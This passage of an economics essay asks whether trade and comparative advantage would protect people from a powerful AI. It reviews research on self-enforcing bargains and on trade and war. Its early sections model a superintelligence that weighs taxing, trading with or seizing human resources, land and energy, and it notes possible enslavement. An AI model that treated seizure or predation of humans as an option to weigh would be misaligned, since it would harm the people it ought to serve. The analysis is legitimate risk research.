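Their argument then rests on comparative advantage and on which resources are scarce for AI. Suppose a large computer can spend an hour either producing research worth $1,000 or doing as much bookkeeping as a person does in 50 hours. If every computer is busy, each hour of human bookkeeping frees computing time worth $20. If the person can live on $5 an hour, any wage between $5 and $20 leaves both the person and the AI better off. As the research becomes more valuable, the AI will pay more to avoid interrupting it.

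This works only while computing power is scarce. Unlike Alice, an AI can run another copy of itself on any available computer. If it can always get another hour of computing for $10, it will keep adding computers until an extra hour of research is worth no more than that. Work that would take a person fifty hours of bookkeeping then costs the AI $10, so it will pay a person at most 20 cents an hour.

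The argument also fails if AI runs short of energy or land, which people need too. Suppose that computing power is scarce, as before, but the land and energy needed to support a person for each hour of work could instead run the computer for six minutes. Those six minutes would produce research worth $100, while the person's hour of work is worth $20. The AI would outbid the person for the land and energy in a market, or take them if nobody could stop it. A shortage of chips protects human workers only because people don't need chips to live.

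Critics often compare human workers with horses, as the economist Wassily Leontief did in the early 1980s. Horses kept a comparative advantage after tractors and lorries arrived, since using a horse for some jobs would still have freed a machine for something better. But that work was no longer worth the cost of feed and stabling, so owners stopped keeping horses for it. On this view, workers' prospects depend on whether they produce more than it costs to keep them alive, and an AI can lower the value of human work without making food any cheaper.

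One reply is that people, unlike horses, own land, buildings and, for now, the computers, so they could live on rent and dividends even if nobody wanted their labour. This is a good answer to the worry about wages but a weaker one to the worry about seizure. People who live on rent have a lot that an AI could take and little to offer it in exchange, so an AI that stopped respecting their property would save the rent and lose nothing else.

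Another comparison likens people facing a much stronger AI to ants, which people either ignore or poison. Ants are weak, but they also cannot understand an offer or keep a promise. If they could, people might pay them in sugar to clean machinery or stay out of kitchens. People can make agreements, so the comparison may be too gloomy. Still, an AI that could make agreements with people might not find them worth paying. People use land and energy every year, while getting rid of them would be a one-time expense, and the better AI becomes at their work, the less it would lose without them.

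### Whether a superintelligence would tax people or rob them

Thompson (2026) is more optimistic in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that is far more capable than the best humans and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. He first assumes that a government can still punish the AI, then removes human defences one at a time.

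While people can punish theft, the AI trades if it expects them to do so. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 6 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can take everything, or skim off a smaller amount that gives people no reason to leave. With the same numbers as for the stationary bandit, it gets 50 once by taking everything and then 5 a round after people have left, or 25 a round by skimming. It skims if δ is at least 0.56.

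In this case people must be able to leave with their productive capacity, as the foreign merchants did when they moved from Bruges to Aardenburg. At least one rival must also take less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. If the rivals agree to treat people equally badly, people gain nothing by moving.

Thompson then removes the rivals, so that people cannot escape. The AI is now Olson's stationary bandit, and if it is patient enough, it taxes people instead of taking everything. Thompson expects it to be very patient, since a digital system can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed, as a safety measure, training AI systems to care only about the near future. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful system more likely to take everything at once.

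He also thinks that such an AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, so that people would invest more. But as with any absolute ruler, nobody could hold it to the promise.

The AI does not trade for anything in either of these cases. Thompson acknowledges that it might enslave people, and argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so raised output. He claims that people would avoid complete predation, but many of those who worry about AI would also regard permanent enslavement as a catastrophe.

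His calculation also assumes that the AI can do little with human resources once it has robbed their owners. It gets a small amount each round because people have stopped producing, and it never puts its own machines on their land. Suppose that it could. Taking everything still yields 50 at first and taxing still yields 25 a round, but the land and energy it has seized now go on producing:

| What the AI gets each later round after taking everything | Taxing people is better if δ is at least |
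|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 25 or more | never |

As in the horse problem, no amount of patience protects people once the AI could get as much from the land without them as it gets by taxing them. Thompson argues in a footnote that comparative advantage would still protect them, because a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power than making zinc and would leave that to people. This works only if processing power stays scarce and the AI doesn't need the energy and land that people use. If it needed people only until it had built enough machines, it would tax them until then and take the rest afterwards.

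Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AI systems have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no reason to preserve future output, so he turns to Leeson's villagers. People produce only enough to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. If waiting for zinc it has paid for is worth 6δ, and ignoring people is worth 4, it will pay as long as δ is above two-thirds, like the caravan.

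By Thompson's own payoffs, a patient AI in this last case leaves humans better off than a permanent ruler would, because it gives them the full gains from trade instead of taxing them. This conflicts with his description of each case as worse for humans than the one before. A ruler can wait and take what people make later, but a party that can rob them only once has to buy it.

He concludes that complete predation occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. The table suggests that the third condition is too strict, since a patient AI would also take everything if it could replace people cheaply enough.

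Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop. They would still need something it wanted and could not more easily take.

Refusing to produce has a similar weakness. The villagers could protect ivory and wax this way because the caravans relied on them to collect both. An AI that can mine zinc for less than people charge has no reason to pay them in advance. If it wants the land and energy that people use even at subsistence, it can take them because they already exist. It might still prefer human miners, but it could force them to work. Leeson's villagers faced that danger too, since keeping their stocks low did little to protect them from caravans that came for slaves.

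## Whether people keep bargains when cheating becomes more profitable

Telser's condition predicts that people will keep a bargain until they would gain more by breaking it than the relationship is worth. This is hard to test, because the value of a relationship lies in trades that have not happened yet. Some economists have looked for markets where the gain from cheating changes quickly while the value of future trade stays about the same. Others run games in a laboratory, where they can set both.

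### Roses in the week of Valentine's Day

Kenyan rose growers can sell abroad through the Dutch auctions, which check the quality and make sure that buyers pay, or directly to foreign wholesalers. Courts are little help with direct sales because roses wilt. A wholesaler can refuse to pay and claim that the flowers arrived in bad condition, and the grower cannot prove otherwise. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) surveyed 74 producers for *The value of relationships* and found that only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer. Fewer than a third of those contracts covered the volume, quality and timing of deliveries.

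Most wholesalers pay the same price all season, while the auction price rises and falls with demand. Suppose a wholesaler pays 10 cents a rose and expects 100,000 roses in the week of Valentine's Day, when they would sell for 25 cents each at auction. The grower gives up €15,000 by delivering them to the wholesaler, who could then save €10,000 by refusing to pay. If both keep their word only because it is profitable, the relationship must be worth at least €15,000 to the grower and €10,000 to the wholesaler, for a total of at least €25,000, the auction value of the roses.

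Macchiavello and Morjaria used customs records to make this calculation for the week when cheating was most tempting in each relationship, which was the week of Valentine's Day in about 40% of cases. On average, the relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its usual weekly revenue. These figures cannot test the prediction, because they were calculated by assuming it is true. A grower who delivered out of honesty would also appear to have a valuable relationship.

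How shipments respond to the auction price is a better test. If the value of the relationship limits how much each side can trust the other with, a 10% rise in the auction price should reduce the shipment in the week when cheating is most tempting by about 10%, keeping its auction value the same. The estimated reduction was 9.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 17%. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks when auction prices were high. Growers and wholesalers therefore seem to have kept their bargains by making them smaller, like the worker in Ray's model who can credibly promise only eight and a half hours a day.

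The estimated value of a relationship also rose by about half each time its number of past shipments doubled. Macchiavello and Morjaria think this is because buyers gradually learn which growers they can depend on, which makes the relationship worth more to both. If both sides knew from the start how reliable the other was, the number of past shipments should make no difference.

The violence that followed Kenya's disputed presidential election in December 2007 was a harsher test. Ethnic clashes broke out in several parts of the country in January, a few weeks before Valentine's Day. Farms in those areas lost half of their workers on average and could not fill all their orders. Their auction sales fell by about 50%, but their deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16%, even though the auctions were paying more than most direct buyers. Many farms also paid higher overtime wages to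 keep production going.

Deliveries to direct buyers held up best in relationships with about 500 past shipments, and less well in both newer and older ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain that growers work hardest for a reputation that is valuable but not yet secure, because a new relationship is not yet worth much and a buyer who has dealt with a grower for many years will not lose faith over one bad month. Delivering also seems to have helped growers keep their buyers, since relationships in the affected areas were more likely to survive into the next season if the grower had been reliable during the violence. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the industry returned to its earlier sales volumes the next season.

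This is good evidence that people will give up an immediate profit to protect future trade. But the most a grower could gain by cheating was the auction premium on some roses, and the wholesaler would still have been in business afterwards. The study therefore supports the prediction for breach but does not test it for seizure.

### Coffee contracts when the price jumps

Rose traders can reduce a shipment when the auction price rises, but a coffee mill that has promised a set quantity at a set price cannot, so a price rise gives it more reason to break its promise. Blouin and Macchiavello, in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, studied 967 loans to 272 mills in 24 countries. Before the harvest, a mill agrees to sell coffee to a foreign buyer, and a lender advances money against that contract. The mill uses the loan to buy coffee cherries from farmers, then processes them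 and ships the coffee, and the buyer repays the lender. The contracts are formal, but buyers find them almost impossible to enforce in court.

A coffee mill that fails to deliver may be unable to, or it may have found a better price elsewhere. To tell these apart, Blouin and Macchiavello compare two kinds of contract. A fixed-price contract sets the price in advance, and an indexed contract pays the market price at delivery, plus or minus an agreed amount. If the market price rises unexpectedly, a mill with a fixed-price contract can gain by selling its coffee to someone else, but a mill with an indexed contract has no such reason to cheat. Blouin and Macchiavello measure how unexpected a rise was by comparing the market price on the delivery date with the futures price for that date when the mill signed the contract.

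An unexpected 10% rise in the world price increased defaults on fixed-price contracts by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average default rate of 13%. It had no detectable effect on defaults on indexed contracts. This still does not prove that the mills chose to default, because farmers may have demanded more for their cherries when the world price rose, leaving mills with fixed-price contracts short of money.

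Blouin and Macchiavello therefore look at deliveries due after the harvest. By then the mills have paid the farmers, so a price rise can only make a mill better off. The default rate was 5.5% for fixed-price deliveries due in the two weeks before a sudden price rise, and about 20% for those due in the two weeks after. Indexed contracts showed no such jump. The comparison covers only 123 contracts, but the jump is hard to explain unless mills chose to sell elsewhere.

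They conclude that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were deliberate. The higher figure comes from comparing default rates, which were 14.5% when the price turned out higher than expected and 6.8% otherwise. The 7.7-point difference is 59% of the overall rate of 13%. The lower figure comes from the sudden price rises. Because the data came from the lender, they had to infer when a mill had broken its sales contract, mainly from loans at least 90 days late. When they also counted as defaults the loans repaid by the mill itself or by a different buyer, the range was 36% to 57%.

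Mills cheated more when cheating became more profitable, as the theory predicts. But even when the price had risen unexpectedly, fewer than 15% of fixed-price contracts ended in default. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the median mill's relationship with its buyer and lender was worth 44% of the value of the contract. Leaving the loan aside, such a mill would lose by defaulting if the price rose 20% above the contract price, but gain if it rose 60%. Much of the increase in defaults did come when the price was 50% to 80% higher than expected. However, the 44% estimate comes from a model that assumes mills weigh gains against losses in this way. Price rises also had less effect on mills that had dealt with their buyer and lender for longer or on a larger scale, which is more independent support for the theory.

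Mills that defaulted were less likely to get another loan from the same lender, especially if they had defaulted after a price rise. Yet almost all of them were still in business years later. Their ability to survive the loss of a lending relationship may help explain why some of them took the higher price.

When prices fell, buyers could have refused the coffee and bought it for less elsewhere, but defaults did not increase. Blouin and Macchiavello explain that buyers had usually protected themselves against price changes in the futures market, so backing out of a purchase could leave them unable to meet other obligations that courts would enforce.

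Counting broken contracts understates the problem, because people avoid bargains they expect the other side to break. Buyers tend to offer fixed prices to the mills they trust most. The other mills sign indexed contracts, which give them no reason to cheat but leave them exposed if the price falls, so they produce less. Some mills with fixed-price contracts also produce less, because lenders will not risk lending them enough. Blouin and Macchiavello calculate that the average mill produces about 16% less than it would if contracts were perfectly enforceable. Fear of seizure could also cause losses that a count of seizures would miss, as in Anderton and Carter's model of raided shipments.

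### Cooperation in repeated laboratory games

In these markets, nobody could observe how much each side valued the future or what it expected of the other. Experimenters can control how much the future matters by setting the chance of another round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) reviews prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people played for money with the same partner until the game ended at random. It pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. Most people played many games, each with a new partner.

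The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game, when cheating an honest partner pays moderately well:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round, but experienced players respond strongly. Experiments in the 1970s and early 1980s found weak effects because they gave people only one game under each set of conditions. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with a fixed number of rounds to games in which another round was always possible, and found that people cheated less in the second kind. The prospect of more trade therefore matters apart from the length of the game.

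The same estimates can be used to predict how honesty changes when cheating pays more. In the goods game with a 0.75 chance of another round, about 71% of people in their fifteenth game should start out honest if cheating an honest partner pays 4. The figure falls to 64% if cheating pays 5, as in the original game, and to 56% if it pays 6. Honest trade is an equilibrium in all three cases, so the folk theorem gives no reason to expect this decline. The method assumes that cooperation changes smoothly, so it could not detect a sudden collapse at the point where honesty stops being an equilibrium.

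Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, it falls to low levels as people gain experience. But many people still cheat where it can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute this to uncertainty about what the partner will do.

This uncertainty can matter a lot in the goods game. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer will either cheat in every round or stay honest until she cheats, and she has the same two options. If the chance of another round is 0.5, the lowest at which honest trade is an equilibrium, honesty is as good as cheating for her only if she is certain that the buyer is honest. If the chance is 0.55, she has to be at least 69% sure of his honesty. The required confidence falls to 50% at 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and 6% at 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that most people cooperate only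 when honesty is the better choice even for someone who seriously doubts their partner.

People in the experiments also cooperated less when an honest player stood to lose more from being cheated, which supports this explanation. In theory, the size of that loss doesn't affect whether honest trade can be an equilibrium, because nobody cheats in that equilibrium. But it would matter to people who worried about picking the wrong partner.

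An honest player who was cheated in these experiments lost a little money and could retaliate in the next round. Someone who trusts a partner capable of destroying them risks much more, so they would need to be more confident in that partner before cooperating, as in the stag hunt between humans and AI systems.

### Fighting over what each side produces

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat can take only what is at stake in one round's trade. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) let pairs of people fight over everything they had both produced. Suppose each player starts a round with 100 points. Both choose at the same time how many to spend on fighting, and the rest become goods. If neither spends anything, both keep their 100. Otherwise they fight, and a player who spends 60 against 40 has a 60% chance of winning. The winner decides how much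 of the loser's goods to take.

In this basic version, 76 people played ten rounds against changing opponents and ten against the same opponent. If players care only about their own earnings and don't mind risk, each should spend 50 on fighting in every round. Against changing opponents, they spent 52 on average in the first round and 72 by the tenth. Winners took everything 88% of the time. Spending rose because players who had spent less than their opponent spent much more in the next round, while those who had spent more did not make equally large cuts. The average player earned only 37 points a round.

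When people faced the same opponent every round, average spending fell to 38 points, but pairs differed widely. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful round. They spent about 55 points on fighting and earned 46, when they could have doubled their earnings by stopping. The other 13 pairs were at peace for an average of 7.7 of the ten rounds and earned 94. Everyone knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, so by backward induction no pair should have stayed at peace. These 13 pairs mostly did, although they too spent more on fighting in the last round.

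Eight of the 13 peaceful pairs fought before they made peace. In every case, peace followed a round in which one player had spent nothing on fighting and so was certain to lose if the other spent anything. After such rounds, peace followed 44% of the time if the winner took a relatively small share of the loser's goods, but only 6% of the time if the winner took a larger one. There were only 33 such cases, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, they suggest that ending a conflict requires one player to risk being robbed and the other to pass up most of the chance to rob.

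Another 130 people played versions in which losers could destroy their own goods before the winner took them. In one version, the loser first saw what share the winner wanted, so winners could avoid the destruction by asking for less. Against changing opponents, winners then asked for about 65% instead of taking nearly everything, and players spent 46 points on fighting instead of 63. Average earnings rose from 37 to 47. In the other version, losers had to decide before they knew what the winner would take, so winners could not prevent the destruction by asking for less. Losers destroyed everything 30% of the time, and earnings did not improve.

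Destroying goods did not help opponents make peace when they met repeatedly. Payments may work better. Lacomba and colleagues cite an experiment by Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta in which the chance to pay the other side made conflict less common, even when the agreement was not binding.

The players in the main experiment had nothing to trade, so they gained from peace only by avoiding the losses from fighting. They also could not eliminate each other, because a player who lost everything in one round started the next with another 100 points and could fight back. This makes the game more like repeated raiding than seizure. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, where the loser earned nothing for the rest of the match, the prospect of more rounds made people fight more often.

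## Whether trade prevents violence in practice

The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace", because nations that trade come to depend on each other. Shortly before the First World War, the writer Norman Angell argued that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly to pursue. The war showed that a high cost does not always stop governments from fighting, though it did not prove him wrong about the cost itself.

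Modern liberal theorists of international relations make the more cautious claim that trade lowers the chance of war by giving both sides more to lose. Realists, who think states care above all about their own security, reply that dependence makes a state vulnerable. They expect a dependent state to consider seizing the resources and markets it needs, as Jack Snyder (2015) explains in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a state can use a partner's one-sided dependence to coerce it.

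The same trade can give a country reasons both to avoid war and to start one. A country that imports oil would lose its supply by fighting the seller, but it also has a reason to want the seller's oil fields.

### Trade and conflict between pairs of countries

Most studies examine every pair of countries in every year to test whether pairs that traded more were less likely to clash. Wars are too rare for reliable statistics, so researchers usually count militarized disputes, which also include blockades, border violations and threatening troop movements.

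*The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) studied the years from 1885 to 1992 and found that trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations each substantially reduced the risk of a dispute. Immanuel Kant had proposed similar supports for peace in 1795, and *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis) calls the three a tripod. Democracies also tend to trade more, so researchers have to separate the effects of the three.

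Katherine Barbieri had reached the opposite conclusion in *Economic Interdependence* (1996). Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 270 disputes and 14 wars. Countries with extensive economic ties were more likely to have disputes, but no more or less likely to go to war. She thought trade was most likely to bring peace where the two sides depended on each other equally.

Part of the disagreement is about which countries to compare. Bolivia and Nepal, for example, hardly trade and never fight because they are so far apart. Including thousands of such pairs in a study can hide a link between trade and peace. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Oneal and Russett found no link across all pairs from 1950 to 1992, but a clear one among neighbours and pairs that included a major power, where most disputes occur.

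Trade can also look dangerous because countries that are close together trade more and have more to fight about. Barbieri accounted for shared borders but not for distance, which may explain some of her result.

Ward, Siverson and Cao, in *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, doubt that these methods can settle the question. They argue that the standard models treat each pair of countries as independent of the others, although one war can draw in many countries. They tested well-known results on data that had not been used to fit the models, and concluded that the models captured quirks of past data rather than the causes of disputes.

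### Whether trade brings peace or peace brings trade

Merchants avoid countries they expect to be at war, so peace also produces trade. Even a reliable link between trade and peace would therefore not show that trade caused the peace.

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, measured this effect for 1950 to 2000. They estimated how much two countries would normally trade given the size of their economies, the distance between them and other ties. In the year of a military conflict, trade was 22% below that level by one method and 38% below it by another. Trade took about 17 years to recover fully. By the second method, trade was already unusually low in the three years before a conflict, but this result disappeared when they changed the benchmark country.

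Researchers have tried several ways to isolate the effect of trade on conflict. One is to compare conflict with trade from several years earlier. Another is to estimate the effect of trade on conflict and the effect of conflict on trade together. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) used this second method and found that conflict reduces trade, but that trade still promotes peace. *Causes of Peace*, which covers 1885 to 1992, also reports that trade reduces disputes, especially those in which soldiers die.

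A more convincing approach is to find something that changed trade for reasons unrelated to politics. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, use the fall in the cost of air transport between 1962 and 2014. Cheaper air freight made a big difference to trade between countries such as Lithuania and Iraq, which are less than 3,000 km apart by air but 14,000 km by sea. It made little difference to trade between Germany and Norway, which already had a short sea route. If trade prevents conflict, the risk of conflict should have fallen most for pairs like Lithuania and Iraq.

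Doubling the trade between two countries reduced their chance of a military conflict by about 30%, according to a CSIS article co-written by one of the researchers behind the study. Governments that traded more were also less likely to see each other as threatening rivals. The researchers got a similar result from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

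This method assumes that cheaper air transport affected conflict only through trade. Planes also carry tourists, students and migrants, who might make two countries friendlier even if they traded no more than before. Still, the method gives better evidence than simply comparing countries that trade a lot to those that trade little.

### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues did not find that the world became much more peaceful as it globalised, although it should have if trade prevents war. Trade and conflict both rose before the First World War and both fell between the wars. After 1945 trade grew and conflict declined, but the rapid growth of trade in the 1990s brought no clear further decline.

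They explain this by separating a country's trade with its rival from its trade with everyone else. Trade with the rival makes war more costly because war interrupts it, while trade with other countries makes war less costly because a country at war can still buy from them. In their model, wars start because governments bluff about how willing they are to fight. The two sides can usually reach a deal despite the bluffing when war would cost them both a lot, but talks are more likely to fail when it would cost them less.

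Their data mostly support this. They used their estimates to calculate the risk of a military conflict in 2000 between countries less than 1,000 km apart, and then what it would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level:

| Level of trade | Chance of a military conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
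| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

On these estimates, thirty years of globalisation raised the risk of conflict between nearby countries by about a fifth and had very little effect on the risk between distant ones. The model also implies that globalisation makes a world war less likely, because if the whole world split into two hostile camps, neither would have outsiders to trade with.

The evidence that trade with the rest of the world raises the risk of conflict between two countries is stronger than the evidence that trade with each other lowers it. When Martin and colleagues compared the same pairs of countries over time, they still found the first effect but not the second, which they attribute to poor records of trade between countries in conflict. The Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?* summarises a 2016 study by Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, which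 found that openness to world trade also promotes peace, particularly between distant countries. The two studies may conflict less than they seem, because Martin and colleagues' main estimates imply that openness stops raising the risk for countries more than about 3,000 km apart.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Between 1970 and 2000, trade between nearby countries more than doubled as a share of their income, yet Martin and colleagues calculate that this increase reduced the risk of conflict by only about 7%. Feng and colleagues' estimate of the reduction from a doubling of trade is at least four times as large.

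### What governments expect from future trade

These studies measure past trade, but an attacker gives up only future trade. Dale Copeland therefore thinks dependence on trade prevents war only while a state expects the trade to continue. A state that expects to lose access to what it needs may go to war to secure it.

Suppose a country gains 10 a round from trade with a neighbour, could gain 50 by seizing the neighbour's oil fields, and has a discount factor δ of 0.9. If it expects trade to continue indefinitely, trade is worth 100 and it keeps the peace. If it expects an embargo after two more rounds, trade is worth only 19, so it attacks. In a third case, the country gains only 2 from trade this round but expects to gain 10 in every later round. Trade is then worth 92, so it keeps the peace. A researcher who looked only at current trade would expect peace in the embargo case and war in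 the third case.

Japan is the usual historical example of a country going to war after losing trade. It bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when the United States cut off the supply. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. But the United States had cut off the oil because Japan was already expanding by force, so Japan's poor trade prospects were partly a result of its own aggression.

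Copeland's view fits the theory of self-enforcing agreements better than the older liberal claim does, because the value of continuing the exchange keeps a promise credible. Nobody can observe what a government expected, but trade agreements offer an indirect test because they make future access to a market more secure. Ohio State News' *Trade agreements help prevent military conflicts, study shows* describes research by Edward Mansfield and others, who found up to 45% fewer military disputes between countries that belonged to the same agreement. This is what Copeland would predict, but governments may also prefer to sign such agreements with countries they don't expect to fight.

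Trade can also change what a country expects by changing who is stronger. *Microchips and sneakers* presents evidence that trade's calming effect can fade as the weaker partner gets better at turning its gains from trade into power. That partner is then a rising rival that may soon be able to dictate the terms.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In 2021 the European Union bought more than 40% of its imported gas from Russia. German governments had defended this trade partly because they thought it would moderate Russian policy. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 anyway and lost most of its European gas market.

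Russia's invasion of Ukraine is strong evidence that a large volume of trade is not enough to keep a country peaceful. It is much weaker evidence on whether trade reduces the risk of conflict, because most conflicts would still happen even if trade cut that risk by 30%. Russia's leaders may also have wanted control of Ukraine enough to accept a large economic loss, or expected to win within days.

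The trade was also a weak deterrent because most of it was not with Ukraine. Russia sold its gas mainly to the European Union, while its trade with Ukraine had shrunk since it annexed Crimea in 2014. If Russia attacked Ukraine, it would lose its European customers only if they chose to stop buying. They had kept buying after 2014, and Germany had backed a new gas pipeline, so Russia had some reason to expect them to keep buying again. Stopping would also hurt the buyers, which made it harder for them to threaten Russia convincingly. Realists can fairly cite this as a case where dependence weakened the buyer.

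In most of the models in which trade discourages violence, an attack ends trade automatically. But when the trade is with bystanders, they have to be willing to end it, just as the German merchants had to leave Bruges together. Russia could also sell more of its oil to China and India. In Martin and colleagues' model, alternative trading partners like these reduce what a country loses by going to war.

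Copeland's theory can explain the invasion under opposite assumptions about what Russia expected. If Russia expected Europe to keep buying its fossil fuels, it had little to fear from invading. If it expected Europe to move away from them, it had little future trade to protect. Unless researchers establish what Russian leaders expected before the war, the case cannot confirm the theory.

### Tariffs, sanctions and the United States and China

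Since the invasion, many governments have tried to depend less on potential enemies. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) argues that this can both strengthen a country's bargaining position and make war more likely.

Suppose that a war would cost the United States 10 and China 6. If they split the benefit of avoiding it equally, the United States has to make a concession worth 2, because it has more to lose. Suppose American tariffs then reduce trade, so that war would cost the United States 8 and China 5. The concession falls to 1.5, but the total cost of war also falls, from 16 to 13, so each side has less reason to compromise and a bluff is more likely to end in war.

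Mayer and colleagues apply this reasoning to trade data. They estimate that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. The concessions had disappeared by 2015 because the United States had come to depend more on Chinese goods. Trade had made war less likely over the same period.

In their model, the best American tariff on Chinese goods would be 13% if war were impossible, but it is 8% once they include the risk of war. It rises back to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls below 60%. These figures depend on a hypothetical conventional war and on assumptions about how likely diplomacy is to succeed, so they show the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

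*Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, a 2026 study, also reports that governments have increasingly replaced military confrontation with economic coercion over the past decade. In *Quantifying Trade Destruction from Bombs & Bullets vs. Taxes and Sanctions*, a summary of the study's results, Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) report that both fighting and hostile trade measures greatly reduce trade, and that retaliation adds to the losses over several months. They estimate that worsening relations since 2015 have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

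Sanctions may be a welcome alternative to military force, but a government that frequently uses them teaches its partners not to count on future trade, and in Copeland's view, expecting future trade keeps them peaceful. A sanction deters best if the target believes that trade will resume once it complies, just as a trader has reason to pay a fine only if others will deal with him afterwards.

### Hindus and Muslims in Indian ports

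Trade has not always protected minorities who live by it. Mobs have repeatedly attacked ethnic Chinese traders in Indonesia, for example. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, argues that trade keeps the peace between groups when each offers something the other cannot easily copy or seize, and when both share in the gains.

Muslim traders in medieval India met both conditions in towns that traded across the Indian Ocean. The pilgrimage to Mecca gave them access to an enormous market and a network of contacts that Hindus could neither steal nor copy. Any Muslim could join this trade fairly easily, so competition kept prices down and Hindus shared in the gains. Inland, Hindus could set up their own trading networks, and in towns that depended on Muslim rulers the two groups often competed for the same patrons.

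Jha compared 59 medieval ports with 476 other towns. Between 1850 and 1950, 10% of the ports had at least one riot between Hindus and Muslims, compared with 42% of the other towns. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed, which would normally suggest more violence. After adjusting for geography and other differences, Jha still found about one-fifth as many riots in the ports as in the other towns.

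Muslim traders might have chosen towns that were already tolerant. To check this, Jha used natural harbours, which sheltered ships from monsoon storms and had no obvious connection with tolerance. Towns that became ports because of their harbours showed a similar reduction in violence. However, only 17% of towns with a natural harbour that never became medieval ports had a riot, so some of the raw difference in rioting between ports and other towns may come from being near the coast.

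The peace also lasted long after the trade that had encouraged it. Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of the ocean routes by the eighteenth century, and silt had closed some of the harbours. Yet from 1950 to 1995 the former ports were still about half as prone to riots as similar towns. Fear of losing the old trade cannot explain this. Jha thinks trade led people to build institutions that outlived it, such as joint businesses, charities that served both groups and customs that kept them in different occupations. In Surat, a former port, Muslim merchants known as Bohras paid for clinics that also treated their neighbours.

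### Israeli voters with shares

People can also underestimate how much a conflict harms them. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) tested whether owning financial assets would change how Israelis voted. Before the March 2015 election, they randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish voters to a control group or to a group that could trade Israeli or Palestinian assets for up to seven weeks. Each portfolio started with $50 or $100. They asked about politics in separate surveys, and almost nobody guessed that the surveys were connected to the trading.

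In the group offered assets, 31% voted for parties that supported restarting peace talks, compared with 25% of the control group. Parties sceptical of talks received 31% of the votes in the group offered assets and 36% in the control group, though this smaller difference could more easily be due to chance. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

The effect was at least as strong among the third of participants whose portfolios the researchers cashed out just before the election, so participants were not simply protecting their investments. People who had traded assets became more likely to think that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy. Israeli assets changed votes about as much as Palestinian ones, so a financial stake in the other side was not necessary for the effect.

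The experiment therefore supports only part of the argument that trade promotes peace. It shows that people may become more willing to make concessions when they notice what conflict costs the economy. It did not measure violence, and the voters did not trade with Palestinians.

### How far the evidence carries over

Most of the conflicts in the studies of states were not attempts to destroy the other side. Only 19% of those in Martin and colleagues' full data were wars, and even a war usually leaves both countries in existence. The evidence therefore mostly concerns limited force between parties that will have to deal with each other again. It provides little information about an attacker that could eliminate its partner and keep everything.

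States also make decisions through leaders, who may not bear the losses themselves, much as American settlers left taxpayers to pay for their wars. The same amount of trade may therefore restrain a merchant, or any other party that bears all of its own losses, more than it restrains a government.

Jha's two conditions are probably the easiest part of this evidence to apply elsewhere, because they concern what each side has to offer rather than what kind of party it is. Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population in the ports of Malabar, in south-west India, and local rulers could have robbed them. A writer of the time noted that the rulers left them alone because their trade made the towns prosper. A weak party has no such protection if its wealth consists of land or machines, or if the stronger side can learn its skills. AI systems can copy many human skills, so this precedent is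 less comforting for people dealing with them than the low number of riots suggests.
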